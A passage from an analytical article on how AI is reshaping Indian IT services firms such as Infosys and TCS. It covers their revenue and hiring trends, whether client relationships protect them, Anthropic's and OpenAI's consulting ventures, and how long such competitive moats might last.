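AI revenue is growing at Infosys and TCS, but their other revenue is shrinking. Infosys's AI revenue rose from 8.2% to 10.5% of the total in three months, while total revenue grew by only 1.2%, so the rest of the business must have shrunk by a little over 1%. For the previous quarter, TCS (2026) reported total revenue of $7.6 billion and annualised AI revenue of $2.6 billion. Annualised AI revenue then rose to $3.1 billion, which adds about $125 million a quarter, but total revenue grew by only about $40 million, so TCS's other revenue also shrank by about 1%. At that rate, the older business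 would lose roughly 5% a year. Some of the shift may just be relabelling, if the companies now count existing work as AI revenue.

The companies do not expect a quick recovery. Infosys lowered its revenue growth forecast for the year to March 2027 from 1.5–3% to 1–2% (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *Infosys cuts FY27 revenue growth guidance to 1-2%, Q2 profit rises 6%*). *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28* (IANS, 2026) covers a BNP Paribas study of 15 companies, whose shares had fallen about 23% in 2026 before they reported their second-quarter results. BNP Paribas writes that clients are demanding a share of the productivity gains and that the companies now expect a recovery only in the year to March 2028.

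Profits have held up better than sales. TCS kept an operating margin of 24% and Infosys 21% (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures*). The companies have apparently used AI to cut costs about as fast as clients have pushed down prices, but it is uncertain whether they can keep doing so.

#### Who is losing work

The five largest companies added 16,055 employees between April and September, compared with 3,097 a year earlier. But the earlier figure was low because TCS was laying off staff, more than 12,000 according to Reuters and nearly 20,000 according to Business Standard. The companies also usually hire new graduates at this time of year, so the increase is weak evidence of rising demand.

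V. Balakrishnan, a former Infosys finance chief, told Reuters that "the pyramid model is gone", meaning Indian IT companies no longer need many junior engineers under a few senior ones. That seems premature, since Infosys still aims to hire 20,000 graduates this year and TCS expects to hire 25,000.

Mid-level employees are in the most trouble. Neeti Sharma, who runs the staffing company TeamLease Digital, said that layoffs exceeded replacement hiring, particularly among people with five to 12 years' experience in maintenance, manual testing and support. Someone who has maintained a bank's payment system for eight years probably knows a lot about the bank. By laying off such people, the companies may be losing some of the institutional knowledge that Amodei thought would protect them.

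### Do relationships protect revenue?

There is some good evidence that the biggest clients of TCS are staying. TCS (2026) reported in April that 66 clients paid it at least $100 million a year, two more than a year earlier, and 139 paid at least $50 million, up by nine.

But the companies with the most relationships are growing more slowly than some mid-sized rivals. Revenue at TCS, Infosys, Wipro and HCLTech grew by 1% to 3% in the quarter to June. It grew by 16% at Persistent and by a third at Coforge, though acquisitions probably account for some of Coforge's growth. Phil Fersht of HFS Research, which advises the industry, says that smaller companies win work by sending senior people quickly and being flexible on price. A huge workforce used to be a selling point, but clients now care less about it.

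Clients also have new ways to judge a supplier they don't know. Nitin Rakesh, the chief executive of Mphasis, said that requests for written proposals "are turning into hackathons", because clients want to see a working system before they choose. HCLTech reportedly signed a contract with the German utility E.ON in 2025 under which it receives nothing for the first year and later payments depend on results. A client that pays only for results risks less by hiring a supplier it doesn't know, so trust is worth less. But few small companies can afford to work unpaid for a year, so contracts like this one still favor large companies.

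Relationships seem to get a company invited to bid when a contract comes up for renewal, but they don't seem to let it charge much more than other bidders. This is fairly encouraging for the founders in Kamath's audience, because a new company without established contacts at a bank can still win business there if it has something good to demonstrate.

### Anthropic as partner and competitor

Amodei told Kamath that Anthropic was starting to work with "most or all" of the big Indian IT companies, and that these companies were better than Anthropic at consulting and integration, particularly in India. A week before the episode came out, Anthropic (2026) announced a partnership with Infosys to build agents for telecoms, banking and manufacturing. Amodei said in the announcement that a model can do well in a demonstration and still be far from ready for a regulated industry, and that Infosys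 had the expertise to close that gap.

In June, Anthropic (2026) announced that TCS would give Claude to 50,000 of its staff, about one in twelve, and build products on it for insurers, banks and others. These partnerships suit Anthropic well because TCS and Infosys do the slow work of getting Claude into large companies, while Anthropic sells the tokens. But the Indian companies have not tied themselves to one supplier. Infosys says it works with both open-weight and closed models, and HCLTech has a partnership with OpenAI.

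Ten weeks after the podcast, Anthropic started a services business of its own. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) describes a venture with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs, in which engineers build Claude systems for mid-sized companies such as community banks. Anthropic said its consulting partners would still lead work at the largest companies. In *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture*, Lichtenberg (2026) wrote that the venture put Anthropic in direct competition with the world's biggest consulting firms.

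The venture, now called Ode, has $1.5 billion of planned investment. *Anthropic's Enterprise AI Venture Buys Consultancy* (Hornstein) reports that it launched in July and bought a consultancy in August. *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic and the private equity firm Hg plan a similar venture with offices in London and Berlin.

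OpenAI (2026) went further in May, announcing a majority-owned Deployment Company with more than $4 billion to spend and about 150 engineers and specialists from a consultancy it was buying. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) reports a second purchase that would take the number of engineers into the hundreds. TCS had 584,519 employees in March, so neither venture can replace the Indian companies soon. But the ventures don't need as many people as TCS if AI does most of the coding.

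OpenAI and Anthropic also found a quick way around the relationship moat, at least among mid-sized companies. They let private equity firms take stakes in their new consulting businesses, and those firms can encourage the companies they own to become clients. TCS took decades to build relationships of this kind. OpenAI says that the investors and consultancies behind its venture sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. The investors include McKinsey, Bain & Company and Capgemini, so some of the companies that might lose work to the venture will share in its profits.

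Amodei was right that the work is hard, though. In November, The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* reported that the investors and AI companies behind such ventures were still working out how to charge clients and hire enough engineers. Indian IT companies have the same pricing problem but far more engineers.

### Physical work and semiconductors

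The other protection Amodei named was physical work. Kamath asked what a 25-year-old should choose for the next decade, excluding anything with "a physical interface". Amodei somewhat ignored that condition and suggested part of the AI supply chain, such as semiconductors, partly because it involves the physical world and traditional engineering. Anthropic spends enormous sums on computing and would benefit if more people made chips.

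Demand for this work is growing. According to Kashish, HCLTech won a data-centre programme worth over $100 million, and a large semiconductor company chose it to help develop new chips. TCS plans to build one gigawatt of data-centre capacity in India, which had about 1.4 gigawatts in early 2026.

But a *tailwind* is growing demand, which also attracts competitors, so it doesn't protect a company the way a moat does. A lot of chip design also happens in software, where AI can help a rival as much as it helps HCLTech. Factories and data centres are much harder to copy because they cost so much, which is also why a founder in JP Nagar cannot build one. A small company could still design a specialised chip or maintain factory machines, but it would have to find its own protection from competitors.

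AI can also do work in the physical world. In February 2026 Vijayakumar said HCLTech already earned over $100 million from "physical AI", whose uses included autonomous robots at hazardous industrial sites.

### How long a moat lasts

Kamath had doubts about this. He compared the IT companies to the operator of an early steam engine, whom the owner needed less and less. (NDTV's *What's Anthropic's Plan In India?* credits the comparison to Amodei, but in the transcript it is Kamath's.) Kamath thought relationships would become less important too, since he might soon use AI to handle some of his own.

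Amodei replied that every chain of companies ends with consumers, who are people. That is true, but it doesn't help an IT company much, since its client is usually another business. A manager who buys software for a bank could have an agent compare suppliers every month and draft a letter asking the current one for a discount. Agents could also weaken the moat without replacing people, by letting a small newcomer answer a hundred clients as promptly as TCS does. TCS's large staff of account managers would then be worth less. A manager may still prefer a supplier that has fixed problems at two in the morning before, and agents cannot give a newcomer that history.

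Amodei conceded that in the long run, for which he gave no dates, AI might surpass most people at basically everything, including relationships and robotics. The Free Press Journal called this a reminder that his reassurances to the Indian IT industry "come with an asterisk". Amodei advised watching what AI does and adapting one step at a time.

If he is right about the long run, a moat based on doing something AI can't do will last only until AI can do it. Moats based on contracts and legal responsibility could last longer, because when models improve, a contract stays in force and a company is still legally responsible for a failed payment system. But these moats would protect less if clients could do most of the work themselves and needed only a small contract with whoever took responsibility.

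A temporary moat can still be worth having. Suppose a moat protects a profit of $1 million a year, and investors want a 10% return. The moat is worth $10 million if it lasts forever, $6.1 million if it lasts ten years and $3.8 million if it lasts five. A founder who builds the five-year moat for $2 million makes a good investment, but one who spends $5 million on it, believing that clients will always want to deal with a person, spends more than it is worth even if the clients stay for all five years.
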